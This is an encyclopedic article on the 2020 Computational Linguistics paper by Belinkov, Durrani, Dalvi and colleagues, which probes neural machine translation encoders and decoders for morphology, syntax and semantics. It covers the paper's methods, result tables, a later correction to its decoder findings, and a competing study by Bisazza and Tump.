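# Fahim Dalvi and "On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models"

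## The article, its authors and its method

Neural machine translation (NMT) uses a neural network to translate sentences from one language into another. The network learns only from pairs of translated sentences, without being given a grammar, a dictionary or a list of which words are verbs. In *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2020) asked what such a network learns about language. They looked at word forms, sentence structure and meaning, and tried to find out which parts of the network hold each kind of information. Fahim Dalvi, a software engineer at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) in Doha, is the third of the article's five authors.

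The question arose from a change in how engineers build translation systems. The statistical systems that preceded NMT had separate components for fluency, word choice, word order and morphology, which covers the endings, prefixes and other changes in a word's form that mark features such as case, number and tense. An NMT model has a single network, and training adjusts all of it to improve the translations. Within a few years NMT had overtaken the statistical systems. Studies that compared the two found NMT output more fluent, with better word forms and better handling of dependencies between distant words. The single network was evidently doing the work of the old components, but nobody could identify which part of it handled word order, for example, so developers worked largely by trial and error.

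A network also could not get word forms right by memory alone. Belinkov and colleagues cite a finding by Matthias Huck's group on the Czech word for "kneecap". A collection of 50,000 sentence pairs contained only one of the word's forms, and the group needed 50 million pairs, more than exist for most languages, to see them all. A model that translates Czech well has to learn something more general about how Czech words change form.

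### Publication and authorship

The journal *Computational Linguistics* received the manuscript on 30 November 2018 and a revised version on 21 July 2019. It accepted the article on 17 September 2019 and printed it in 2020 as the first 52 pages of volume 46. Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues presented the work at the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2020. QCRI funded the work as part of a collaboration with MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and a Harvard initiative on mind, brain and behavior partly supported Belinkov.

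Belinkov was then at MIT and Harvard, James Glass was at MIT, and Nadir Durrani, Dalvi and Hassan Sajjad were at QCRI. A note on the title page marks Belinkov and Durrani as equal contributors. The article does not list individual contributions, so Dalvi's share is unknown. According to his Hamad Bin Khalifa University staff page, *Fahim Dalvi*, he received a master's degree from Stanford in 2016, joined QCRI as a research associate that year, and has been a software engineer in the Arabic Language Technologies group since 2017.

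The article combines and extends three conference papers from 2017, all co-written by Dalvi. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) tested how much NMT models learn about parts of speech and word forms. In *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, which was presented in late 2017 and went online the following January, Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) added classes of meaning and compared the network's layers. In *Understanding and Improving Morphological Learning in the Neural Machine Translation Decoder*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2017) studied the decoder, the half of the network that produces the translation. The 2020 article describes how to extract information from the decoder in nearly the same words and equations as that paper, and this is the closest published link between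 Dalvi and a particular part of the article.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Each model in the article has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one word at a time. Both are stacks of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sequence one unit at a time and keep a memory of what came before. Layer 0 is the word's embedding, a vector of 500 numbers that is the same wherever the word occurs. Above it are two to four hidden layers, each taking the output of the layer below as its input. In the standard set-up, the encoder has two LSTMs at every hidden layer, one running left to right and the other right to left, so from layer 1 upward a word's vector also depends on the words around it. For each word of the translation, an attention mechanism gives the decoder a weighted average of the encoder's vectors, with more weight on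 the most relevant source words.

Once the NMT model is trained, the authors freeze its parameters. They run sentences through it and record the activations for each word, either at a single layer or at all layers joined end to end. The resulting vector is the word's representation. They then train a probing classifier, a separate and much simpler model, to predict a linguistic label from that vector, and measure its accuracy on sentences that were not in its training data. High accuracy means that the label can be recovered from the representation. It does not mean that the NMT model uses this information when it translates, a limitation that critics of probing have emphasized.

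One sentence from the article shows what the labels look like:

| Word | Part of speech | Semantic tag | CCG supertag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | NP | PER | `NP` |
| receives | VBZ | ENS | `((S[dcl]\NP)/PP)/NP` |
| Netanyahu | NP | PER | `NP` |
| in | IN | REL | `PP/NP` |
| the | DT | DEF | `NP/N` |
| capital | NN | REL | `N` |
| of | IN | REL | `(NP\NP)/NP` |
| USA | NP | GEO | `NP` |

In the part-of-speech column, NP stands for proper noun, so "Obama" and "USA" share a label. The semantic tags distinguish them, with PER for a person and GEO for a geopolitical entity. ENS marks an event in the simple present.

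CCG (combinatory categorial grammar) supertags carry more information. Each one encodes a word's role in the whole sentence by specifying how the word combines with its neighbors. NP means a noun phrase, a forward slash means "takes what follows on the right", and a backslash means "takes what precedes on the left". The tag for "in" shows that it takes a noun phrase on its right ("the capital of USA") and yields a prepositional phrase. "Receives" takes a noun phrase on its right, then a prepositional phrase, then a noun phrase on its left, and yields a declarative sentence. The classifier can predict that tag from the vector for "receives" alone only if the vector reflects much of the surrounding sentence.

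The article illustrates morphological tags with the German translation, "Obama empfängt Netanyahu in der Hauptstadt der USA". The tag for "empfängt" ("receives") is `vvfin.3.sg.pres.ind`, which means finite verb, third person, singular, present, indicative. The first "der" is a feminine singular article in the dative, and the second is a plural article in the genitive. A word-based model has an identical vector for both at layer 0, so no classifier could tell them apart there. A classifier could separate them only by using the context that higher layers add to the vectors.

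The probing classifier is a logistic regression. It holds one vector of weights for each possible label, multiplies each with the word's representation to get a score, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Belinkov and colleagues name the method without printing the formula, but Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, a companion paper on individual neurons, write it out for the same type of classifier:

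$$P_\theta(l \mid x_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the representation of word $x_i$, and $\theta_l$ is the weight vector for label $l$. Training looks for the weights that minimize the cross-entropy loss, where $l_i$ is the correct label of word $i$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i)$$

(The companion paper adds two penalties on large weights, which help to single out important neurons. The 2020 article does not mention them.)

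To illustrate the formulas with invented numbers, suppose there were only three labels and "receives" scored 2 for VBZ, 1 for NN and 0 for IN. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. VBZ is correct, so the word adds $-\log 0.67$, or about 0.4, to the loss. If IN had been correct, the word would have added about 2.4, and training would have shifted the weights much further.

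With a four-layer encoder, the classifier receives 500 dimensions × 4 layers × 2 directions = 4,000 numbers per word. The decoder runs only left to right, so the classifier receives 2,000 numbers per word there. Czech has 1,004 morphological tags in this data, so even a "simple" classifier for them would have about four million weights with 4,000 inputs.

### Pairs of words, pieces of words and the decoder

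Some linguistic facts are about pairs of words. In the example, "Obama" is the subject of "receives" and "Netanyahu" is its object. Linguists draw such a relation as an arrow from one word, the head, to the other, the modifier. The authors take the vectors of the head and the modifier at the same layer, join them end to end, and train the classifier to predict the relation. They apply this task, called dependency labeling, to syntactic relations such as subject and object and to semantic ones such as the originator of an action or its location.

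The task is much easier than parsing a sentence. The authors give the classifier two related words and the direction of the arrow between them, so it only has to label the relation, and it labels each pair independently. They defend this simplification by arguing that many parsers also work in two stages, first drawing the arrows and then labeling them.

The model's input symbols, called translation units, can be words, subwords or single characters. The article uses two methods of splitting words into subwords. BPE (byte-pair encoding) starts from characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring sequences, here 50,000 times. It does not use grammatical information, and it splits "shooting" into "sho" and "oting". Morfessor splits words into likely morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, so "shooting" becomes "shoot" and "ing".

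In all these models except the word-based ones, a word may have several vectors but still only one label. The authors tried two ways of getting down to a single vector. One averages the vectors of all the units in the word. The other keeps only the last unit, or, in an encoder that runs in both directions, joins the left-to-right vector at the last unit with the right-to-left vector at the first. At those positions each LSTM has just finished reading the whole word. Keeping the last unit gave better morphological tagging in every comparison:

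| Language and translation unit | Last unit | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, BPE | 78.5 | 76.3 | 2.2 |
| German, characters | 80.5 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Czech, BPE | 78.6 | 76.4 | 2.2 |
| Czech, characters | 88.3 | 84.9 | 3.4 |
| Russian, BPE | 80.0 | 78.3 | 1.7 |
| Russian, characters | 88.8 | 84.4 | 4.4 |

The gain ranges from 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points, so the article uses the last unit throughout. The method is also new relative to the 2017 morphology study. That study's character-based models combined the characters into one vector per word before the LSTM, which ruled out a comparison with true subword or character models.

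Extracting vectors from the decoder takes one more step, because the decoder produces words instead of receiving them. The authors run the encoder on the source sentence, then feed the decoder the correct translation word by word, as in ordinary training. To get the representation of a given target word, they enter it as the word the decoder has just produced and record the decoder's state. The model uses that state to predict the following word, so the vector serves a slightly different purpose from an encoder vector. Dalvi and colleagues had already pointed out this difference in 2017.

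### Why a linear classifier

The classifier's only input is a vector or a pair of vectors. If it labels the two occurrences of "der" correctly, the NMT model must have encoded the relevant context in their representations. A classifier that could read the rest of the sentence might work out the answer by itself, so its accuracy would be weak evidence about the NMT model.

The authors also chose a linear classifier because they wanted to compare representations, not build a good tagger. The 2017 studies had used a slightly more powerful classifier with one hidden layer. In the morphology study, Belinkov and colleagues argued that if the representations are good, a non-linear classifier should be able to extract the information in them. They reported that a linear classifier gave lower scores but similar trends. The 2020 article cites other work, including Belinkov's 2018 MIT doctoral thesis,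 *On Internal Language Representations in Deep Learning*, in which a stronger classifier also tended to raise all the scores without changing which representation scored highest. If this pattern holds, the change of classifier should not affect the article's conclusions about layers and translation units, but it does make the absolute scores hard to compare with those of 2017.

### Languages, training data and labels

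The translation experiments pair English with German, French, Czech, Russian, Spanish and Arabic, and also translate Arabic into Hebrew and German. The languages differ in how much grammatical information their word forms carry and in how much their sentence structure differs from that of English. The authors trained most models on about 2.5 million sentence pairs from news, TED talks and proceedings of the European Parliament. For some experiments they used two million sentences from a United Nations corpus, which has the same sentences in six languages, so they could keep the English sentences the same and change only the language of the translation.

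The classifiers need labeled sentences for training, and the quality of the labels varies by task. Labels for parts of speech and morphology mostly come from automatic taggers. The German, English and Czech classifiers were trained on 14,498 automatically tagged sentences and tested on another 8,172. The syntactic labels come from human-annotated collections, Universal Dependencies for relations between words and the English CCGbank for supertags. The labels for semantic relations come from a treebank of English and Czech.

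The article also counts its semantic tags as human-made "gold" labels, but there is some doubt about this. In the earlier study of semantic tagging, Belinkov and colleagues said they used the "silver" part of the dataset, whose labels humans had not fully checked. The 2020 article repeats the layer-by-layer scores from that study unchanged, so at least those scores are based on silver labels.

There are practical reasons to use automatic labels. A decoder needs a source sentence before it can produce anything, so decoder experiments require sentences with both a translation and linguistic labels, and human-labeled collections of that sort are hard to find. Tagging the translation data also keeps the classifier on the same sort of text as the NMT model, with fewer unknown words. However, "accuracy" then means agreement with another program, including its mistakes. This probably has little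 effect on comparisons between two layers or two translation units, since the same mistakes affect both, but a figure such as "85% of Czech tags correct" needs more caution.

### What to compare the scores with

An accuracy of 85% could be impressive or trivial, depending on how hard the task is, so the article compares its morphology scores with several reference points.

The lowest, the majority baseline, gives every word the label it most often has in the training data, and gives unknown words the most frequent label overall. In the German example, it would assign the same tag to both occurrences of "der" and get at least one wrong. It is still fairly hard to beat, because most words have one dominant label.

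The upper point of comparison is a network of the same design as the NMT models, which the authors trained to turn sentences into sequences of tags instead of translations. Comparing it directly with a probing classifier is not quite fair, because the tagging network was trained on all the translation data, while the classifier is a logistic regression trained on a small sample. So the authors also froze the tagging network, extracted its representations, and trained the same sort of linear classifier on them. The main difference in that comparison is what the underlying network had been trained to do.

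| Task and language | Majority baseline | Classifier on NMT representations | Classifier on the tagging network's representations | Tagging network itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology, German | 68.3 | 80.5 | 89.6 | 92.7 |
| Morphology, Czech | 70.4 | 85.2 | 90.5 | 95.7 |
| Morphology, Russian | 74.8 | 87.7 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| Morphology, French | 84.7 | 88.2 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| Part of speech, German | 88.4 | 94.0 | 95.4 | 98.3 |
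| Part of speech, English | 90.1 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Part of speech, French | 92.6 | 96.3 | 98.5 | 99.2 |

Take Czech morphology. The majority baseline reaches 70.4%. Representations from a character-based NMT model bring this to 85.2%, which cuts the errors in half. Representations from the network that learned to tag reach 90.5%, and that network, left to do its own tagging, reaches 95.7%. Training to translate thus gets about three quarters of the way from the baseline to what training on the tags themselves achieves with the same classifier. The last step, from 90.5% to 95.7%, has nothing to do with translation. It suggests that a linear classifier misses some of what a full network can use, so 85.2% may well understate what the NMT representations contain. (The Czech score for character models is 88.3% in the comparison of last unit and average. The article does not explain the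 difference.)

The authors' summary says that NMT representations always beat the baseline, but the size of the gain varies by language. By the same measure, Russian gets about four fifths of the way, German a little over half, and French less than a third, only 3.5 points above the baseline. In other experiments by the same group, NMT models scored close to the baseline or below it. In their companion paper, Dalvi and colleagues report 88.0% for French morphology from an NMT model, against a majority baseline of 89.5%. In the 2017 study of layers, single hidden layers scored between 90.5% and 92.5% on English parts of speech, where choosing the most frequent tag for each word already gave 91.95%. Those models read whole words, and the 2017 study also took one layer at a time from an encoder that ran in a single direction. An NMT model's margin over the baseline seems to depend a good deal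 on its translation unit and on which layers the classifier can use.

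## Word structure: layers, characters and a corrected decoder result

Belinkov and colleagues tested layers and translation units separately. To compare layers, they probed four-layer BPE models for morphological tags, one layer at a time. Layer 1 gave the best single-layer results across five language pairs, and accuracy usually fell slightly with each higher layer. They found the same pattern in the decoder, in models with two or three layers, and in models that read characters.

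The 2017 morphology study, in which Belinkov and colleagues used two-layer encoders, gives a sense of the sizes involved:

| Task, language and translation unit | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, German, words | 91.1 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Part of speech, German, characters | 92.0 | 95.2 | 94.6 |
| Part of speech, French, words | 92.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Part of speech, French, characters | 92.9 | 95.9 | 95.6 |
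| Part of speech, Czech, words | 76.3 | 77.0 | 75.7 |
| Part of speech, Czech, characters | 78.3 | 79.1 | 80.6 |
| Morphology, German, words | 87.6 | 89.5 | 88.7 |
| Morphology, German, characters | 88.8 | 91.2 | 90.5 |

Layer 1 scores 0.7 to 3.2 points higher than layer 0, probably because its vectors reflect the surrounding words. Layer 2 scores 0.1 to 1.3 points lower than layer 1. The only exception is the Czech character model, and it looks like a misprint. The last two numbers in its row seem to be swapped, because the paper elsewhere gives 79.1% as that model's top-layer score.

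The second layer still improved translation, raising the BLEU score of the Arabic–Hebrew models by 1.1 with words and 0.6 with characters. Dalvi and his coauthors guessed that higher layers deal more with meaning, and later tested this.

The classifier did clearly better with the joined vectors of all four layers than with any single layer, so the higher layers must contribute something about morphology that it cannot get from layer 1 alone. A higher layer can bring in information from neighboring words, or rearrange what is already there so that a linear classifier can use it. The classifier drew on several layers for nouns and verbs in particular, though layer 1 still contributed most. Some of the gain may also come from the longer vector, which gives the classifier four times as many weights.

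### Words, subwords and characters

The choice of translation unit makes a much bigger difference. The authors trained separate models on words, BPE subwords, Morfessor subwords and characters, using BPE throughout for the language not under study. Characters gave the best morphological tagging for every language pair, followed by Morfessor, BPE and words. The gap between characters and words reached 14 points and was widest for Czech and Russian. In English, which has few word forms, it was only 1.2 points. The ranking was the same in the decoder.

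Morfessor and BPE cut words into pieces of similar size, so Morfessor's lead over BPE suggests that the position of the cuts matters. Unlike "oting", a piece such as "ing" carries the same grammatical information in thousands of words.

Most of the advantage of characters comes from words that the model has rarely or never seen. When a word is unknown, a word-based model can use only the context, while a character-based model can also use the word's ending. But unknown words cannot explain the whole gap, because they make up only 6.1% of the words in the Czech classifier's test set and 6.6% in the Russian one. Even if the character-based model got all of them right and the word-based model got all of them wrong, they would account for less than half of a 14-point difference. The rest must come from words that the model had seen, mainly rare ones.

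The 2017 study looked at this more closely in Arabic, using an Arabic–Hebrew model. Using characters improved part-of-speech accuracy by 14.3 points overall and by 37.6 points on unknown words. The word-based model often mislabeled nouns with a definite article as nouns without one. The character-based model rarely did, presumably because Arabic writes the article as a prefix, "Al-". Accuracy also improved a great deal on plural nouns, which usually have a regular suffix. It barely changed on conjunctions and particles, because these are few and frequent, so they all appear many times in the word-based model's training data.

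If better morphology made for better translation, the character models should also have the highest BLEU scores. They do in only one of four cases:

| BLEU by source-side unit | Characters | Morfessor | BPE | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–English | 29.0 | 28.5 | 28.4 | 27.5 |
| German–English | 34.9 | 35.5 | 35.6 | 34.0 |
| English–German | 30.0 | 29.9 | 30.2 | 29.7 |
| Russian–English | 21.3 | 22.5 | 22.4 | 20.9 |

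Word-based models rank last in every comparison, so using units smaller than words seems to help. Otherwise, the rankings for morphology and translation quality differ. Belinkov and colleagues point to Czech, where characters do best on both, and attribute the weaker German result to the language's long-distance dependencies, which character models handle less well. The Russian result is harder to explain. Characters beat BPE by almost nine points on Russian morphology, but the character model's translations score 1.1 BLEU lower.

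### The decoder result and Dalvi's follow-up

The 2017 morphology study also compared the encoder with the decoder, but Belinkov and colleagues later replaced the decoder result they first published. In the version they presented in July 2017, the classifier identified 89.62% of Arabic parts of speech from encoder vectors but only 43.93% from decoder vectors. Poor translation into Arabic could not fully explain this gap, because the French–English model had a BLEU score of 37.8 and its decoder still reached only 54% on English.

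The authors suspected that the attention mechanism was lowering the decoder's accuracy. When they trained a model without it, accuracy rose to 50.38% in the decoder and fell to 74.10% in the encoder. They concluded that a decoder with attention can rely on the source sentence and so learns "impoverished representations" of the words it produces.

Dalvi was first author of a paper on the problem that November. Dalvi and colleagues proposed that the encoder and the attention mechanism already supply enough information about the target language's word forms, so the decoder has little need to learn it. They trained two-layer, word-based models on TED talks, with 210,000 sentence pairs for German and 122,000 for Czech. For each word of the translation, they found the source word with the highest attention weight and gave the classifier that word's encoder vector, alone or joined to the decoder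 vector.

| Input to the classifier | German morphology | Czech morphology |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder vector, translating into English | 89.50 | 77.00 |
| Decoder vector, translating from English | 44.55 | 36.35 |
| Decoder vector, model without attention | 50.26 | 42.09 |
| Decoder vector plus most attended source word | 60.34 | 48.64 |
| Most attended source word alone | 43.43 | 36.36 |

The encoder vector of an English word predicted the tag of its German or Czech counterpart about as well as the decoder vector did. Combining the two vectors gave much better predictions, so each must contain information the other lacks. Dalvi and his coauthors offered two explanations for the encoder's result. Words and their translations share some properties, as when nouns are mostly translated as nouns, and the encoder may also store information about the target language for the attention mechanism to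 use.

Even the combined vectors scored well below the encoder on its own language. The authors saw room for improvement and tried three ways of teaching the decoder morphology directly.

In joint generation, the decoder outputs the translation and then the tags of all its words. This requires no change to the network, but it puts every tag far from its word. In "Obama empfängt Netanyahu in der Hauptstadt der USA", each tag would come eight positions after its word, and the attention mechanism would have to go through the source sentence twice.

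In joint-data learning, every source sentence appears twice in the training data, with a marker at the start that indicates whether the model should produce words or tags. This also leaves the network unchanged, but the doubled data makes training slower, as Dalvi and colleagues noted in their conference slides.

Multi-task learning changes the network itself. The decoder gets two output layers, one for the next word and one for its tag, and they share everything below. Training maximizes a weighted sum of the two objectives:

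$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\sum_n \log P(t^{(n)} \mid s^{(n)};\theta) + \lambda \sum_n \log P(m^{(n)} \mid s^{(n)};\theta)$$

Here $s^{(n)}$ is a source sentence, $t^{(n)}$ its translation, $m^{(n)}$ the tags of the translation, and $\theta$ the parameters of the network. With $\lambda = 0$ the model only learns to translate, and with $\lambda = 1$ it only learns to tag. Translations were best at $\lambda = 0.2$ for every language pair, and giving tagging more weight than that made them worse.

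Joint generation made translations worse, while joint-data learning and multi-task learning improved them modestly. Both gained 0.6 BLEU from English into German. Joint-data learning gained little or nothing for other language pairs, and multi-task learning gained about 0.2 from English into Czech and from German into English. The authors suggested that Czech gained less than German because it had less training data and a larger set of tags. They also suggested that English has so little morphology that the ordinary model had already learned what it needed.

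### The correction

By May 2018 the decoder figures had changed. Belinkov gave new ones in his doctoral thesis, and in October 2018 the authors put out a revised version of the morphology study with the same numbers. Arabic decoder accuracy was now 86.71%, only three points below the encoder. The other decoders improved just as dramatically:

| Decoder | Part-of-speech accuracy, July 2017 | Revised accuracy | Revised paper: accuracy on the next word's tag |
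|---|---|---|---|
| English–Arabic, words | 43.9 | 86.7 | 43.9 |
| English–Arabic, characters | 44.5 | 91.1 | 44.5 |
| English–German | 53.6 | 94.3 | 53.6 |
| English–Czech | 36.3 | 71.9 | 36.3 |
| German–English | 53.3 | 93.3 | 53.3 |
| French–English | 54.1 | 94.4 | 54.1 |

In the revised paper, Belinkov and colleagues present the old numbers as the results of a different test, in which the classifier uses the vector of the current word to predict the tag of the next word. They do not explain why the same numbers were reported in 2017 as results for the current word. Belinkov does not give a cause in his discussion of the decoder either. In *Analyzing Neural MT Representations*, the documentation for the study's code, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues explain how to run the experiments but do not mention a correction.

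In 2017, Dalvi and colleagues tested whether the decoder vector might describe the next word. They reported that accuracy dropped by almost 15 points, so they kept to the current word. This result is hard to reconcile with the revised study, where the scores for the current and next word differ by 36 to 47 points, and the next-word score for Czech matches the one Dalvi and colleagues had reported for the current word.

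The correction also overturned the conclusion about attention. Without attention, the Arabic decoder now scored 85.54%, only slightly less than with it, while the encoder still dropped to 74.10%. So the encoder's representations depend on attention, rather than the decoder's. Characters, which had not helped the decoder in the earlier results, now added more than four points to its score.

The correction thus removed the premise of Dalvi's paper and its evidence that decoders learn more morphology without attention. But the BLEU gains come from comparing the translations of models trained with and without tags, which involves no probing classifier, and Belinkov kept them in his thesis. He also still found that adding the most attended source word improves the prediction of target-side tags. The reported gain of up to 3 points in the decoder's tagging accuracy is less certain, because it appears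 to depend on the same kind of measurement as the low scores.

Belinkov's thesis also gives the three methods a new rationale. Dalvi and colleagues had designed them because the decoder seemed to encode so little morphology, whereas Belinkov writes that the discovery of informative representations in both encoder and decoder motivated them. He uses them to ask whether a decoder that already encodes some morphology can translate better if it learns more. This is a reasonable question, and the small gains are a fair answer.

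The 2020 article repeated the encoder-decoder comparison using larger models and found no notable trend in either direction. In several cases the decoder did better, although it reads only left to right. The rest of the article therefore reports only encoder results. The withdrawn finding had already reached a wider audience, for example through Robohub's *Reading a neural network's mind*, which describes the decoder's weakness as one of the team's discoveries.

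### The effect of the target language

An encoder reads only the source language, but training adjusts it to suit the translation. Belinkov and colleagues therefore asked whether an encoder learns more about Arabic when the model translates into a language that also has rich morphology. They trained models on the same Arabic sentences with English, German or Hebrew translations. The Arabic vectors were best for tagging when the target was English, followed by German and then Hebrew, even though Hebrew's morphology is rich and similar to that of Arabic.

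BLEU scores followed the same order, which suggested that English is easier to translate into and that a model that translates better also learns better representations. To test this, the authors trained an autoencoder, which has to reproduce the Arabic sentence it has just read. It got a very high BLEU score, but its vectors were the worst for tagging, so a high BLEU score is evidently not enough. The authors think that a model learns useful representations only if it has to translate, and that an autoencoder can succeed by memorizing. It can copy a sentence by tracking which words occurred in which order, without representing that two of them are plural nouns.

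In the same comparison for German and Czech, switching the target language between English and Arabic changed part-of-speech accuracy by less than a point, while replacing translation with copying lowered it by more than three. German accuracy was 93.5% with English as the target, 92.7% with Arabic and 89.3% in the autoencoder. For Czech, the figures were 75.7%, 75.2% and 71.8%.

Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, disputed the finding about target languages. They noted that the differences were very small and possibly not significant, and objected to predicting whole morphological tags, which combine gender, number, tense and other features. A model could get better at one feature and worse at another without much change in the overall score.

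Their own experiment used French as the source and Italian, German and English as targets, with the same 1.3 million French sentences from the European Parliament for each. They trained a separate linear classifier for each feature: gender and number for nouns and adjectives, and tense for verbs. They also made sure that no word occurred in both the training and test data of a classifier. This separation matters most for word embeddings, which do not vary with context, so a classifier can memorize each word's label. To show the size of the problem, they assigned a meaningless yes-or-no label to a random half of the vocabulary. When the training and test data shared words, a linear classifier predicted this label with 86% accuracy.

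Once they had removed the overlap, the top LSTM layer still predicted all three features, but the embeddings did no better than the majority baseline on any of them. The layer 0 scores in the 2017 study, such as 91.1% for German parts of speech, may therefore partly reflect what the classifier had memorized about individual words. The result also strengthens the case that the hidden layers derive morphology from context.

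The model that translated into English did not learn morphology best, even though it had by far the highest BLEU score (39.4, against 32.6 for Italian and 25.4 for German). The target language made a major difference only for gender, where Italian came first, German second and English last. Italian nouns often share the gender of their French counterparts, as with "pomme" and "mela" (apple), which are both feminine. German gender is mostly unrelated to French gender ("Apfel" is masculine), and English nouns have no gender.

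To test whether the close relationship between French and Italian explained this, Bisazza and Tump replaced every gender-marked word in the Italian data with its masculine form. The translation model did slightly better on this simplified Italian (BLEU 33.2), but its encoder became much worse at French gender. The two languages were as closely related as before, so the earlier result depended on how often Italian marks gender. The encoder is "lazy": it learns a grammatical feature mainly when the translation needs it. When a single model learned all three target languages at once, average gender accuracy rose from 68% to 77%.

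Bisazza and Tump's evidence on target languages is stronger because they repeated each experiment with five random splits of the vocabulary, tested their results for significance, and changed one property of the target language while keeping the rest fixed. Belinkov and colleagues reproduced their own ranking with German and Czech as source languages and with character models, but in the 2020 article they acknowledge the conflict and call for a more thorough study.

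The Arabic result is hard to reconcile with the explanation given by Bisazza and Tump, who did not test an autoencoder. If an encoder learns the features that carry over directly into the output, Arabic to Arabic should be the ideal case, because every feature carries over unchanged. The likely reason it isn't is that a copying model can pass on the whole word without separating its gender or number from the rest.

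## Sentence structure and meaning: what the higher layers add

For more than a decade before NMT, researchers put great effort into translation systems based on syntactic trees, because linguists describe a sentence as words nested inside phrases. These systems did notably well with German and Chinese, whose sentence structure differs a lot from that of English. NMT models then outperformed them in translation competitions while processing only flat sequences of words. Belinkov and colleagues therefore asked whether NMT models learn sentence structure anyway, and which layers represent it. They probed only encoders for syntax and meaning, so their results don't show how well a decoder represents the structure of the sentence it generates.

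### Syntactic relations and supertags

| Task and language | Majority baseline | Classifier on NMT representations |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relations, German | 69.0 | 91.5 |
| Syntactic relations, Czech | 68.6 | 91.8 |
| Syntactic relations, Russian | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| Syntactic relations, English | 67.1 | 93.4 |
| Syntactic relations, French | 72.4 | 94.4 |
| CCG supertags, English | 72.1 | 91.9 |

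NMT representations remove 71% to 80% of the baseline's errors here, compared with 23% to 51% for morphological tags, partly because the baseline is weaker here. For two related words, it assigns the pair's most frequent label in the training data or, if the pair is new, the modifier's most frequent label. It ignores word order, so it must give the pair "receives" and "Obama" the same label in "Obama receives Netanyahu", where "Obama" is the subject, and in "Netanyahu receives Obama", where "Obama" is the object. A classifier that uses only layer 0 of a word-based model has the same problem.

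English has 1,272 supertags in this data, and the linear classifier comes within 1.2 points of the 93.1% that Wenduan Xu, Michael Auli and Stephen Clark achieved with a recurrent network built for the task.

### Differences between layers

Layer 1 was the best single layer for morphology. For supertags, the best layer is usually the top one, as in these four-layer models that translate from English:

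| Target language | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All four joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 88.15 | 88.70 | 88.80 | 89.50 | 91.60 |
| Czech | 84.90 | 86.20 | 86.60 | 85.10 | 89.90 |
| French | 87.70 | 88.60 | 88.10 | 88.80 | 91.30 |
| Spanish | 87.55 | 88.10 | 88.35 | 88.90 | 91.20 |

Layers 3 and 4 both beat the lower layers only for German and Spanish. Belinkov and colleagues write that they do so consistently, and that Czech is the only case where layer 4 is not the best. In the Czech model, accuracy peaks at layer 3 and then falls by 1.5 points, which leaves layer 4 below layer 2 and barely above layer 1. In the French model, layer 3 scores lower than layer 2.

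The gains from higher layers are also modest. Layer 4 beats layer 1 by 0.2 to 1.35 points, while joining all four layers beats the best single layer by 2.1 to 3.3 points. Layer 1 already contains most of what the classifier needs for supertags, but each layer lacks some useful information that the others contain.

Syntactic relations follow the same pattern. Layer 4 gave the best single-layer results except in the French encoder, where layer 3 did. The authors repeated the experiment with models trained on the United Nations corpus and compared each layer with the next. The higher layer was significantly better in most of these comparisons.

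### Relation type and distance

Averages over all relations don't show where the improvement comes from. Belinkov had already broken the results down by type of relation and by distance in a chapter of his 2018 thesis, and he lists no earlier publication for that chapter. He used models translating from and into English, and trained them from several random starting points. The acknowledgments list Dalvi, Durrani and Sajjad as close collaborators on large parts of the thesis.

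Accuracy on some relations rose by 20% to 25% from layer 1 to layer 4. The largest gains were on dependent clauses, loosely attached phrases, and words joined by a conjunction. Accuracy on subjects and objects also rose steadily with each layer. It rose little for auxiliaries, articles and other function words, because their relations are local and rarely ambiguous. For example, "the" is always the determiner of "capital" when the two are linked, whereas a noun linked to a verb may be its subject or its object.

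The distance between the two words has a similar effect. At layer 0, accuracy drops quickly as they get further apart. In the low hidden layers, distance can reduce accuracy by as much as 25%, but in the high layers the loss is under 5%. Each layer does better than the one below it at every distance. The authors' explanation is that layer 1 receives isolated word embeddings, while higher layers receive vectors that already reflect each word's surroundings, which gives them more information about the sentence as a whole.

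These two breakdowns support the claim about higher layers better than the average gain of about a point does, because they show that the gain is concentrated where a wider view of the sentence should help. They are not independent evidence, though, because clauses tend to be far from the words they depend on, articles are close to their nouns, and the authors did not compare different syntactic relations at the same distance.

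### Word meaning

The lower layers suffice for parts of speech. Semantic tags also label single words, but some of their distinctions depend on the rest of the sentence. Belinkov and colleagues gave the example of "herself" in their 2017 study of layers. In "Sarah bought herself a book" it is reflexive, and Spanish would use "se". In "Sarah herself bought a book" it adds emphasis, and Spanish would use "misma". The word has the same part of speech in both sentences but a different semantic tag.

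The study used four-layer models that translate from English, trained on the United Nations corpus. These are the accuracies on semantic tags:

| Target language | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 81.9 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 87.8 | 88.3 |
| Spanish | 81.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 88.6 |
| French | 81.8 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 87.9 | 88.4 |
| Russian | 81.8 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 88.1 |
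| Chinese | 81.8 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| English (autoencoder) | 81.2 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.1 |

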